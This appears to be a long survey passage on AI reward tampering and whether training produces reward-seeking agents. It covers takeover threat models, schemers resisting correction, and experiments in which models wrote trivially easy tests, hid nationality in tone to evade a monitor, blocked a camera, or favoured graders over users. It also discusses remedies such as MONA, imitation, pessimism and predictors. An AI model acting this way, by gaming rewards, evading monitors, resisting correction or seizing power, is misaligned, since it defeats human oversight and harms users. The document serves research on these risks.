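2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs the costs and benefits of learning.
3. It has no large inductive bias towards the box hypothesis, meaning a strong preference for it before seeing any evidence.
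4. A test of the two hypotheses costs little, according to both of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four lead to the experiment with the paper. The other two are needed for the claim that the agent could then keep control of its reward despite human opposition.

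### Whether the agent would consider the camera

Cohen supports assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points. Cohen accepts that an agent can do well at a narrow task such as chess by trying to win rather than trying to get reward. Whether training on many tasks produces agents that pursue reward is a separate dispute. The video-game example shows that an agent sometimes has to treat a score as evidence about what to do, but not that it will treat reward this way everywhere.

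Assumption 2 also has exceptions. Cohen has designed an agent that violates it, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. An agent that plans well would not test every possibility. For example, if it thought one hypothesis was a billion times more likely than the other and considered only its next five rewards, testing them would waste time.

Assumption 3 is more doubtful, because a learner might favour the box hypothesis as the simpler one. Cohen agrees that an agent that had only played chess would probably do this. "Reward comes from winning" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result.

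The agent's prior can strongly affect whether testing is worthwhile. Suppose the agent weights hypotheses by length, as AIXI does. As in the earlier delusion-box example, it gets a reward of 0.9 per step without tampering or 1 by tampering, and it loses one step's reward if a test fails. If the camera hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe than the box hypothesis, testing is worthwhile for an agent that looks more than about 9,200 steps ahead. If it takes 100 more bits, the agent would have to look more than 10³¹ steps ahead.

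In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen replies that an agent doing useful work in the real world will already need to understand cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds little to what it has to represent. Cohen also compares dismissing the hypothesis without evidence to human dogmatism, which tends to make people generally less competent.

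Designers might try to create the right bias by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen told Hear This Idea that enough measures like this might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and that he would like people to investigate this. So assumption 3 could fail for a capable agent, but nobody has shown how to make it fail reliably.

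### Whether a test would be cheap

Cohen defends assumption 4 by pointing out that the agent needs only one test that sacrifices little reward. To prevent this, people would have to rule out every such test that an extremely capable agent could find.

However, people might notice the test and switch the agent off. Cohen uses this possibility to explain why an agent would have to secure its power before tampering openly, but it also makes early experiments riskier for the agent. The agent would need a test that people either miss or tolerate, such as briefly blocking the camera during ordinary work. It might well find one, depending on how closely people are watching.

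Cohen's essay also acknowledges that assumption 4 combines two claims, that a test is possible and that the agent loses little by testing. If the agent no longer receives rewards, it can't test the hypotheses.

The agent must also plan far enough ahead to benefit from the result. Cohen expects many people and organisations to want agents that pursue long-term goals, so he doubts that short horizons will protect us unless developers choose them deliberately.

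### From controlling the signal to competing for energy

The danger comes from what the agent would do to keep the piece of paper in place, not from the paper itself. People would want to remove it or shut the agent down, so a plan for high long-term reward has to include stopping them. Cohen argues that editing the number in the agent's own memory would not be enough either, because people could still switch off the computer.

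The agent might keep adding protection even once it was fairly safe. Suppose it can expect a total reward of 1 billion unless something interferes. Reducing the chance of losing it all from one in a million to one in 10 million raises the expected total by 900, and the agent's objective subtracts nothing for the energy this takes. In Cohen's example, the agent would build defences against a comet that might hit its sensors. It could always use more energy to strengthen those defences, but people need some of that energy to grow food.

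This step is less secure than the paper test. Cohen also argues that an agent almost certain of maximum reward would avoid risky new actions, such as taking its own computer apart. The same caution could limit the fortress, because an agent would reject a project more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one. The competition has no limit only if the agent keeps finding uses of energy that reduce its risk overall. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's comet and fortress examples make this plausible but don't prove it.

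Assumption 5 covers whether seizing power is possible, and assumption 6 covers whether the agent would win. Cohen treats assumption 6 as almost part of the definition of a dangerously advanced agent. It implies nothing about how soon such an agent might exist. Cohen does not expect that a merely human-level agent could take over.

Other AI systems might not be able to prevent a takeover. If they also maximise reward, the most advanced agent could offer to secure their reward signals along with its own. Giving one system the goal of thwarting another would create a conflict of interest, but Cohen expects this to be unstable because either system could gain an advantage.

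In his essay, Cohen estimates the chance that people survive dangerously advanced AI by adding the chances of several routes to safety. He allows 20% for well-enforced laws, 28% for a small group stopping dangerous AI, 3% for nobody being careless, and 10% for at least one assumption failing in every such agent that careless developers run. The total is 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe. The figures are personal judgements, though Cohen chose generous ones and also favoured survival by adding them as if no two routes could succeed together. Raising the last figure from 10% to 49% would bring the total to 100%.

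### Shorter horizons and approval

A myopic agent counts only rewards in the near future. A test takes up a larger share of that time, so assumption 4 may fail, and a plan that takes years to pay off has no value to the agent. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to raise its reward for the next hour. But if the agent could break the clock that marks the end of the hour, it might prolong its rewards. The length of a safe horizon therefore depends on how quickly the agent could tamper with the clock, which may take much less time than taking over the world.

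Cohen has also proposed sealing a myopic agent in a room with the person who gives it rewards. The agent values only the rewards within the current episode, which ends before the person leaves, or earlier if anything threatens the seal. It can learn from earlier episodes without trying to influence later ones. The design is meant to make assumption 5 false by making outside influence impossible. The agent might still manipulate the person into giving undeserved rewards, and everyone else would benefit only from what that person learned. Cohen does not expect many developers to accept the inconvenience unless regulation requires it.

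*MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, tries to make short-horizon agents useful for longer tasks. At each step, the agent is trained to choose

aₜ = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(sₜ, a) + rᴬ(sₜ, a) ]

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in situation sₜ, and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Training does not pass later rewards back to earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a future reward hack that the overseer does not value.

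The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same feedback for both. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received reward for writing correct tests, and then for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and programs that passed them but did badly on better tests. The *MONA* model earned less observed reward but wrote better programs.

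In another test, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The *MONA* model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

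A third experiment resembled the box and camera. An agent in a gridworld earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected the block going in. An agent with a long horizon used one block to obstruct the camera and pushed both blocks into the hole. The *MONA* agent pushed in one block, as intended. Less accurate approval made its behaviour less reliable, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without causing it to obstruct the camera.

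The overseer's approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the model again learned to encode nationality, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. The method also does not prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering the overseer or copying a test's expected answers into a program.

Approval also limits what the agent can learn. For example, *MONA* says an overseer might not have approved a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Cohen's 2022 essay argued that an agent trained on people's estimates of the value of its actions would be no more capable than an imitator. *MONA* argues instead that its method could exceed human performance, though usually with less observed reward than ordinary training. It considers the method unnecessary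 for the systems of 2025 and recommends better monitoring first.

### Imitation and quantilisers

An imitator learns to predict what a person would do and then does it. It has no reward signal to protect, and no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did would be making an enormous prediction error. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would prefer developers to use only imitation. He mainly worries that they will also want systems that outperform people.

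Others doubt that imitation would be safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that some subroutine inside the imitator could redirect its behaviour.

A quantiliser combines imitation with selection by reward. It samples from the actions a person might take, but only from those in some top fraction q by predicted reward. The quantiliser is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the person to take any given action. If q is 1%, an action that a person would take one time in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000.

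But the agent has only a learned model of the person. In an unfamiliar situation, even a good model may assign a one-in-a-million probability to an action the person would never take, because it can't rule the action out. If that action has the highest predicted reward and q is one in a trillion, the quantiliser will choose it every time. Cohen points out that the quantiliser is then maximising reward.

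Language-model developers face a similar problem when they use a KL penalty to keep a trained model close to its original policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person never takes some dangerous action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. A policy that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

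They also proved a more general result for an ideal imitator that weights programs by length, as AIXI does. Suppose one program imitates the person until some new event E happens, then pursues high reward. If it takes Δ more bits to describe than a program that only imitates, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before E can't change that ratio. After E, the agent can switch to pursuing reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits or less.

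This penalty is small if E and the reward are easy to describe, though it also includes a term that depends on the history and is harder to estimate. More training data helps only because the simplest events are no longer new. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that adding data raises the safe limit extremely slowly.

They then looked for similar behaviour in a real language model. An agent played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive a student's replies sounded. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the agent's original policy. The agent's total KL divergence from that policy was limited to 10 or 20 per conversation. For comparison, best-of-n sampling reaches a divergence of 10 when it picks from about 60,000 outputs.

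With a KL limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student replied with silence. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent used much of its KL allowance at the start, and continuing the silence then used very little more. With a limit of 10, it stayed silent less consistently. In comparisons of the conversations, GPT-3.5 preferred those with the original policy 89% of the time against the limit of 20, and 85% against the limit of 10.

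The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small KL allowance to move an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern. It did not test the theorem's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe, because Mixtral is not the ideal imitator in the theorem and silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns.

### Pessimism and asking for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. For example, suppose one model gives cleaning a probability of 0.9 and waiting 0.1, while another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator cleans with probability 0.7 and waits with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person what to do.

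If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL limit around this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit around the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) proved that the imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer. But someone must be available to answer them, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version with the same guarantee. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a first step, but hesitate to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

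A reinforcement learner can also be pessimistic about the world. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers several plausible world models and judges each plan by whichever model predicts the least reward for it. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 under both the box and camera hypotheses, while covering the camera earns 1 under the camera hypothesis and 0.2 under the box hypothesis. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.7 and 0.2, and continues the honest work. Cohen designed this agent to violate assumption 2, which it does by avoiding a test that might reveal a higher reward.

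When every plan looks bad, this agent asks a human mentor to act. Over time, it approaches or exceeds the mentor's performance and asks for help less often. The authors expect it to outperform some mentors by a wide margin, but outside a toy example they have only informal arguments for this. Too little pessimism would bring back the danger, and too much would leave the agent dependent on its mentor.

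### Learning the goal without seeing reward

Inverse reinforcement learning gives the agent records of human behaviour instead of rewards. The agent infers the people's goal and then pursues it. Cohen argues that the same ambiguity returns. People's actions may have served their wishes, but those actions also caused records of human-like actions to enter the agent's computer. An agent that took producing these records as the goal would seize the computer to keep them coming. Cohen thinks a learner might be more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start than the camera hypothesis.

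Designers could also stop showing the agent its rewards after a certain point. The agent would then try to maximise the reward it would have received, but could no longer test the box hypothesis against the camera hypothesis. If it still thought both plausible, its best plan would be to raise a weighted average of the number on the box and the number the camera sees. A capable agent might put a "1" in front of the camera, guard it, and use its remaining resources to improve the world as measured by the box. Cohen's essay groups Everitt's counterfactual reward agent with this approach, since a safe policy would never reveal what happens when someone covers the camera.

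The 2022 paper did not list this approach among its remedies, but Cohen thinks it could work. However, it prevents the agent from continuing to learn about its goal as circumstances change. The compromise also depends on the agent still giving both hypotheses substantial weight and being able to satisfy both.

### Predictors that don't choose actions

A more radical approach is to build a system that makes predictions but doesn't act on them. Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and others propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts express uncertainty, and neither selects actions to obtain reward.

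In the box-and-camera example, such a system could estimate the probability of each hypothesis and predict what would happen if somebody covered the camera. It would gain no reward by arranging the test. People could use its predictions in research. They could also ask it how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a predictor what people would produce under conditions that don't yet exist. This might yield work more advanced than that of any human in the training data, but still limited to what some conceivable human could produce.

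The safety of this approach depends partly on what people connect to the predictor. A short program could list possible actions, get the predicted reward of each and carry out the one with the highest. The combined system would be an agent that chooses by predicted reward, even though the predictor alone is not. People could also use the predictor to block an agent's harmful actions. But if the agent searches for plans that pass the predictor's checks, a strong search could favour plans whose dangers the predictor underestimates, as with learned reward models.

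## Whether training on reward produces an agent that wants reward, 2022 to 2026

The argument about the box and the camera applies to agents that form hypotheses about where their reward comes from and then plan to get more of it. Engineers seldom program a system to do this. They train a network on reward, and the training determines how the network chooses its actions. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that many researchers had simply assumed this training would produce an agent that aims at reward. Turner, who had completed a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, had made the same assumption.

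In what follows, an agent "wants" something if it chooses actions for their expected effect on that thing. This does not require feelings.

### What one training step strengthens

Policy-gradient training, the subject of Turner's essay, repeats one kind of update:

θ ← θ + α R ∇log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action a that it took in situation s. R is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size. The last term is the change in the weights that raises the probability of a, and the weights move in that direction in proportion to R. The network doesn't have to receive R as an input or predict it.

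In an invented example, a robot picks up a piece of trash with probability

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)]

where x₁ is 1 if the network detects trash, and x₂ is 1 if it predicts that picking up the trash will bring reward. Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. The robot picks up the trash and the reward is 1. With α = 1, the update adds (1 − p)x₁ to w₁ and (1 − p)x₂ to w₂. If the network makes no predictions about reward, x₂ is 0, so w₁ rises to 0.5 and w₂ stays at 0. The robot will now pick up such trash 62% of the time, but it is no more inclined to act for the sake of reward.

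If the network had predicted the reward, both weights would have risen to 0.5. Turner accepts that an agent could come to want reward in this way. Someone who thinks about how rewarding a pizza will be and then enjoys it strengthens that thought, along with thoughts about food and friends. But reward does not by itself create thoughts about reward, so an agent may learn to put away trash without ever having them.

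Training favours whatever earns high reward, but high reward in training does not prove that an agent wants reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet people do not mainly aim to spread theirs. Training also favours everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects just as strongly as agents that seek reward. This example doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, and it works only if the agent always gets reward when it reaches the goal and never otherwise.

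### Agents that search for reward

The main reply to Turner was that some agents plan, so they can choose a rewarding action they have never tried. Their choices therefore depend on more than what past reward has strengthened. The writer Gwern made this argument in a long exchange with Turner.

Turner agreed that reward is the target of a system if most of its success comes from explicitly searching for reward. AIXI is the clearest case, and Turner's essay had already described it as an explicit reward-maximiser. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) points out that best-of-n selection is another. Turner denies that training real systems produces anything like AIXI.

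The two still disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, because its search consults a learned value function. AlphaZero descends from AlphaGo, whose search explored moves by the rule

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + u(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the average estimated value of the positions examined after move a, and u(s, a) is a bonus that encourages exploration. AlphaGo estimated the value of a position partly with a network and partly by playing quick games to the end. AlphaZero relied on its network unless the search reached the end of the game.

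Turner argues that such a system aims at whatever the network has learned to value, which might be winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger that went along with reward in training. Gwern answers that the search corrects the network. For example, the network might rate a capture as a 70% chance of winning, though it leads to a forced loss, and rate a quiet move at 55%. A shallow search chooses the capture, while a search deep enough to find the loss chooses the quiet move. With enough search, every line ends in a real win or loss, so the network's errors no longer matter. In Gwern's view, the network is a store of approximate search results, and the system as a whole optimises reward. Gwern also points out that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make a win more certain, which an agent that valued pieces for their own sake would not do.

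### Whether a value function converges on reward

Gwern's argument depends on the value function approaching the true expected reward. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods achieve this, but only under strong conditions. One method, value iteration, keeps a value estimate for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. In Turner's example, a very rewarding drug is on the other side of the world, and once its value has spread back to the agent's current situation, the agent sets off to take it.

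The method must have information about the drug to do this. An agent that learns from experience gets such guarantees only if it keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't show whether a real agent would ever learn to value tampering. Replying to another defender of the planning argument, Byrnes similarly argues that an advanced agent would face a changing world with too many possible actions to explore, some of them irreversible. Its value function might not approach the true expected reward, so planning to increase one could differ from planning to increase the other.

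Gwern has the stronger case on board games. AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules, each game has a definite result, and the program can play millions of games against itself. An agent asked to invent a new kind of microscope, which is Byrnes's example, has no exact rules to use in its search, and its value function would have to evaluate half-formed ideas. Gwern's argument extends to other agents to the extent that their planning reaches outcomes with a known reward.

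Whether or not training on reward produces an agent that wants reward, AlphaZero would not threaten its own scoring system. Its search calculates reward by applying a fixed rule for winning to simulated boards, and no move in the search edits the computer's record of the result. It could therefore optimise that reward perfectly without any tendency to tamper with the record.

### Reward-seekers trained without planning

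Turner's essay covers only training methods that do not themselves plan. One answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the essay's thesis fails even with this restriction, because a simple training method can produce a network that has learned to pursue reward.

The answer compares two networks that choose between a left and a right lever. At first, only the left lever gives a reward. The first network has no memory. It learns to choose left, and if the experimenter stops training and swaps which lever gives the reward, it keeps choosing left. The second network sees its recent rewards and has been trained through many swaps. After a new swap, it chooses wrongly a few times, perhaps five, and then switches levers, even though its weights no longer change.

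The delay makes sense if rewards are partly random. Suppose, for illustration, that the better lever pays 80% of the time, the other pays 20%, and the initial probability of a swap is 1%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so they rise from 1:99 to 64:99 after three failures and 256:99 after four. At that point a swap is more likely than not, and changing levers becomes the better choice. A network can learn to behave as if it did this calculation, even though the training algorithm contains no model of levers or swaps.

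This refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can only produce fixed habits. It does not show that the second network would pass Turner's test for a reward optimizer, because the lever experiment has no task apart from getting reward. A network can use past rewards as evidence about which lever to pull without being disposed to interfere with the mechanism that delivers them.

### Learned desires and the rule that edits them

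*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which Byrnes published a year before Turner's essay, divides a model-based agent into a planner and a "little demon". The planner understands the world but judges plans only by its desires, which are the learned reward predictor and value function. The demon is the learning algorithm. It compares those desires with the reward and adjusts them, but it understands nothing about the world.

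If the planner rates a situation at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon has to reduce the mismatch, perhaps by lowering the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. Byrnes describes the combined system as a reward-maximising agent, but the planner pursues what it has learned to desire, which may not be reward.

A planner that knows about its reward signal can come to want that signal too. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent prefers more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. Almost all people seem to have at most the weak drive, and Byrnes expects the same of artificial agents that learn in this way.

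One reason is an effect that Byrnes calls "finders keepers". In its simplest form, the learning rule changes desires in proportion to the prediction error

δ = r − (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂)

For the cleaning robot, let x₁ be 1 when the floor is clean and x₂ be 1 when the camera shows a clean floor. Suppose the robot learned early that a clean floor brings a reward of 1, so v₁ is 1. Its world model begins to represent the camera reading only later, and v₂ starts at 0. When the floor is clean and the camera shows it, v₁ already predicts the full reward. The error is 1 − 1 = 0, so v₂ stays at 0, even though the camera reading predicts reward just as well as the clean floor does. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking.

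The order might not always stop the agent from coming to value the camera reading. Byrnes suggests that learning may favour simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas, which could give the camera reading an advantage. The order also works only while the floor and the reading agree. If a picture falls in front of the lens while the floor is dirty, x₁ is 0, x₂ is 1 and the reward is 1. The error is then 1, so the learning rule raises v₂.

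A robot that understood its own learning could foresee that covering the lens would make it want high readings and stop cleaning. It would judge that future by its present desire for clean floors, so it would have a reason to keep the lens clear. Turner uses the same reasoning to argue that a robot trained to put away trash would not press its own reward button, and suggests that this is also why most people avoid wireheading. A robot that doesn't yet understand the consequences of pressing the button lacks this protection, so Turner advises keeping the button away from it until it understands them.

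Byrnes and Turner disagree here with the 2022 argument about the box and the camera, in which the agent learns what to pursue from the test with the paper. Byrnes's planner already has desires about floors. It might be curious about the result of the test, but the planner would not learn from it what to want.

The same foresight gives the planner a reason to resist correction, like the agent that avoided the user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the learning process by default, unless it has come to want that process to continue. People also accept some changes to their own preferences and resist others. Byrnes would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would very much mind ceasing to love his children.

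Human behaviour is the main evidence that learners need not aim at reward, but researchers interpret it differently. Many people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them perfectly rewarding experiences for life. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a contributor with a background in neuroscience suggests that people do try to maximise reward but estimate it badly, because they give too much weight to a few vivid outcomes they imagine, such as a grieving family. On this view, a more capable agent would pursue reward more strictly. No experiment has distinguished this explanation from the alternative that people don't aim at reward, and human desires also have sources other than learning from reward.

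### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Soon after Turner's essay appeared, Paul Christiano objected that an agent aiming at the task will lose some reward if the reward sometimes differs from the task. He argued that an agent that understood the world well would usually score higher by choosing what it expected to bring reward, so training would gradually favour that approach. He did not think limited exploration could prevent this unless reward matched the task almost perfectly in practice. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued in 2022 that models trained on human ratings would learn to get high ratings by whatever means worked, because raters make mistakes.

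Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose a way to predict which motivations training will produce. They treat a model as a collection of patterns that influence its actions, and ask how much each pattern's effects on behaviour would lead training to strengthen that pattern. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score.

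In an invented example, a program earns one point for each of ten tests it passes, plus a score from a reward model, and one of the tests is wrong. A model that wants to write the program the user asked for passes nine tests and gets 0.5 from the reward model, for a total of 9.5. A model that wants to pass tests also satisfies the wrong test and gets 10.5. A model that wants reward does the same and also writes its explanation to please the reward model, which raises its total to 10.9. Training will favour the third model if it is skilled enough to carry out its plan.

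Reward-seeking may also spread because it is useful on every task. If the robot with weights w₁ and w₂ is trained on ten tasks, each task has its own cue, but the prediction that an action will bring reward is common to all of them. After one rewarded step on each task, by the same arithmetic as before, the shared weight is about 2.3 and no task's own weight is above 0.5. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this pressure to be strongest in new training environments, where the model has no suitable habit yet but may be able to work out what would score well.

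That requires the model to know something about its training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, expects advanced models that do real work on the internet to learn this unless developers take steps to prevent it. The knowledge is useful for their tasks, and the information is available to them.

The arithmetic of the ten tasks would equally strengthen any other idea that applied to all ten, such as "this is what the user asked for". Training strengthens reward-seeking more than obedience only where the two lead to different actions and the reward-seeking action scores higher. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure toward reward-seeking by making the reward more accurate. They can also change the training instructions to match what the reward encourages, a technique known as inoculation prompting. If the instructions permit a shortcut, a model that takes it is still following instructions.

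### Simpler aims and earlier aims

Turner's essay also gave a reason to expect aims other than reward to form first. A robot early in training has no more reason to think "this will bring reward" than to think "this will make the wall blue". By the time it understands reward, training will already have strengthened its thoughts about trash. It may then protect its earlier aims, as in the button example.

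This argument applies better to a robot that starts with no knowledge than to a language model. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which contains many discussions of reward and of AI systems that seek it. In the notation of the robot example, x₂ can therefore be 1 from the first step. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that this had weakened the argument, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a model that reliably interferes with its reward signal instead of doing its task.

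A model might also earn high reward through several narrow aims that never combine into one, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one aim for each may be enough, such as passing tests in coding and scoring well with the reward model in conversation. Narrow habits are also quicker to apply than reasoning about what a grader will reward. Such a collection is less likely to be enough when training is more varied.

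Training doesn't search long enough to find the highest-scoring behaviour, and many models finish it without learning cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare predicting what a model will learn to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis needs both a reasonable starting probability and support from the evidence. Suppose a model starts out ten times as likely to follow instructions as to seek reward, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of five. After training, the model is still twice as likely to follow instructions. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a large model.

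Their method also leaves out the possibility that a model will change its motivations by reflecting on them, a gap that *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes as important. A model that began with a mixture of aims could conclude that it cared about only some of them, and its training scores would not reveal which.

### Reward as an end and reward as a means

A model can seek reward for its own sake or because reward helps it achieve something else. Carlsmith calls the first kind a reward-on-the-episode seeker. An episode here is the span of time over which training pushes the model to improve its results, which may be longer than a single conversation. The second kind includes schemers, which seek reward as part of a plan to gain power for themselves or other AIs. They want that power to pursue a goal that extends beyond the episode.

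A model that wants something other than reward may still seek reward, or avoid it, to protect its goals. This is why a schemer tries to score well in training and why Byrnes's planner avoids the reward button. If pressing the button would teach a robot that loves clean floors to want button presses, the robot should leave the button alone. But if a low training score would lead the algorithm to weaken its love of clean floors, the robot should score as highly as it can, even by methods that leave the floor dirty for now.

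| What the model wants | Why it scores well in training | Response to a genuine offer of high reward for obvious misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The task that the reward specifies | The task earns reward | Has no reason to accept |
| Reward on the current episode | It aims directly at the score | Accepts |
| A long-term goal, for which it needs power later | A high score helps it to survive training and gain influence | Probably declines, to avoid exposure |
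| Several narrow aims | Together they cover the training tasks | Depends on the aims |

The last column describes the "honest test" from Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), in which developers offer the model real control over its reward inside a sealed environment and tell it the truth about the situation. A model that cares only about its present reward should take the offer even if it expects to be retrained or withdrawn afterwards, though in practice it may not believe the developers.

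Carlsmith doubts several steps in the case for schemers. Aiming for a high score may not protect a model's goals, because each update still changes the network, and the goals may be hard to separate from the skills that training is improving. The model must also expect its goals to have enough influence later to make the effort worthwhile. If it does not already have long-term goals, training would have to create them through many small changes that each raised reward, but a half-formed scheme might bring no benefit. Carlsmith takes this last objection seriously but does not think it rules schemers out.

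One reason to expect schemers is that only a few goals amount to wanting reward, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to seek it. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls all the goals consistent with an agent's training rewards the "training-compatible goal set". It proves, in a particular formal setting, that an agent that learns a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. The proof assumes that the agent has learned one of these goals, which Turner's account of training does not guarantee. The number of possible goals is also weak evidence about which of them a network can easily learn.

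Redwood Research gives a reason to expect models to have the simpler motive of seeking reward for its own sake. A schemer must retain a rule to stop seeking reward when something else would serve its goal better. If it never uses that rule in training, the rule may fade, leaving only the pursuit of reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* also considers models that seek reward on the current episode the most likely kind of reward-seeker in the near future, and gives a moderate chance to models that want reward in later episodes and guard that goal during training. These are judgements about how several pressures balance, not measurements.

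A model that wants reward for its own sake could want any of several quantities. Policy-gradient methods often strengthen an action according to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so a model that wants return and one that wants the episode's reward behave identically. If rewards arrive along the way, their interests can differ. A model might instead want the number recorded in a log file. It would do well in training as long as it could raise that number only by earning real reward. If it learned to edit the log without changing the reward used in training, training would not strengthen the habit.

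Redwood Research is more concerned about a model that wants to keep its influence over what the AI does after release. Such a model would give up reward now to avoid being replaced, so it would decline the honest test much as a schemer would. Developers who find a model that accepts the offer will want to train that behaviour away. The training might produce a model with better aims, but it could also produce one that wants influence, or one that still wants reward and has learned not to believe the offer.

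## Measuring whether language models act on what their grader rewards, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can learn about a model's motives by offering it high reward only if the model believes the offer. They may learn even less by watching the model work, because if only correct programs pass the grader's tests, a model trying to give the user working code and a model trying to pass the tests will both write correct programs.

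In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a way round this problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right, where a coin usually was, but seemed to have learned to collect the coin. Moving the coin shows which of the two the agent learned. The equivalent for a language model is to make it believe that the grader and the user want different things.

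Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes shows that they are trying to satisfy their grader. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model decided to satisfy the grader instead of the user. However, a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. In tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, 30% to 32% of the transcripts contained reasoning about graders, while 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at the grader.

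Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants does not work well either, because the model may suspect a test. When the researchers tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Another model did what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward siding with them.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

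Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through further training. They used a language model to write thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers set in an invented world, and trained the model under study to predict this text. Models trained this way tend to treat the invented facts as true.

They made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer the longer for-loop. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write programs for ordinary tasks. A model that follows the grader will use more comprehensions in the first copy than in the second, and a model that follows users will do the opposite. The measure is

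gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of programs that have a feature f, here a comprehension. G_f means the grader prefers the feature, and D_¬f means the other party prefers the alternative. If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

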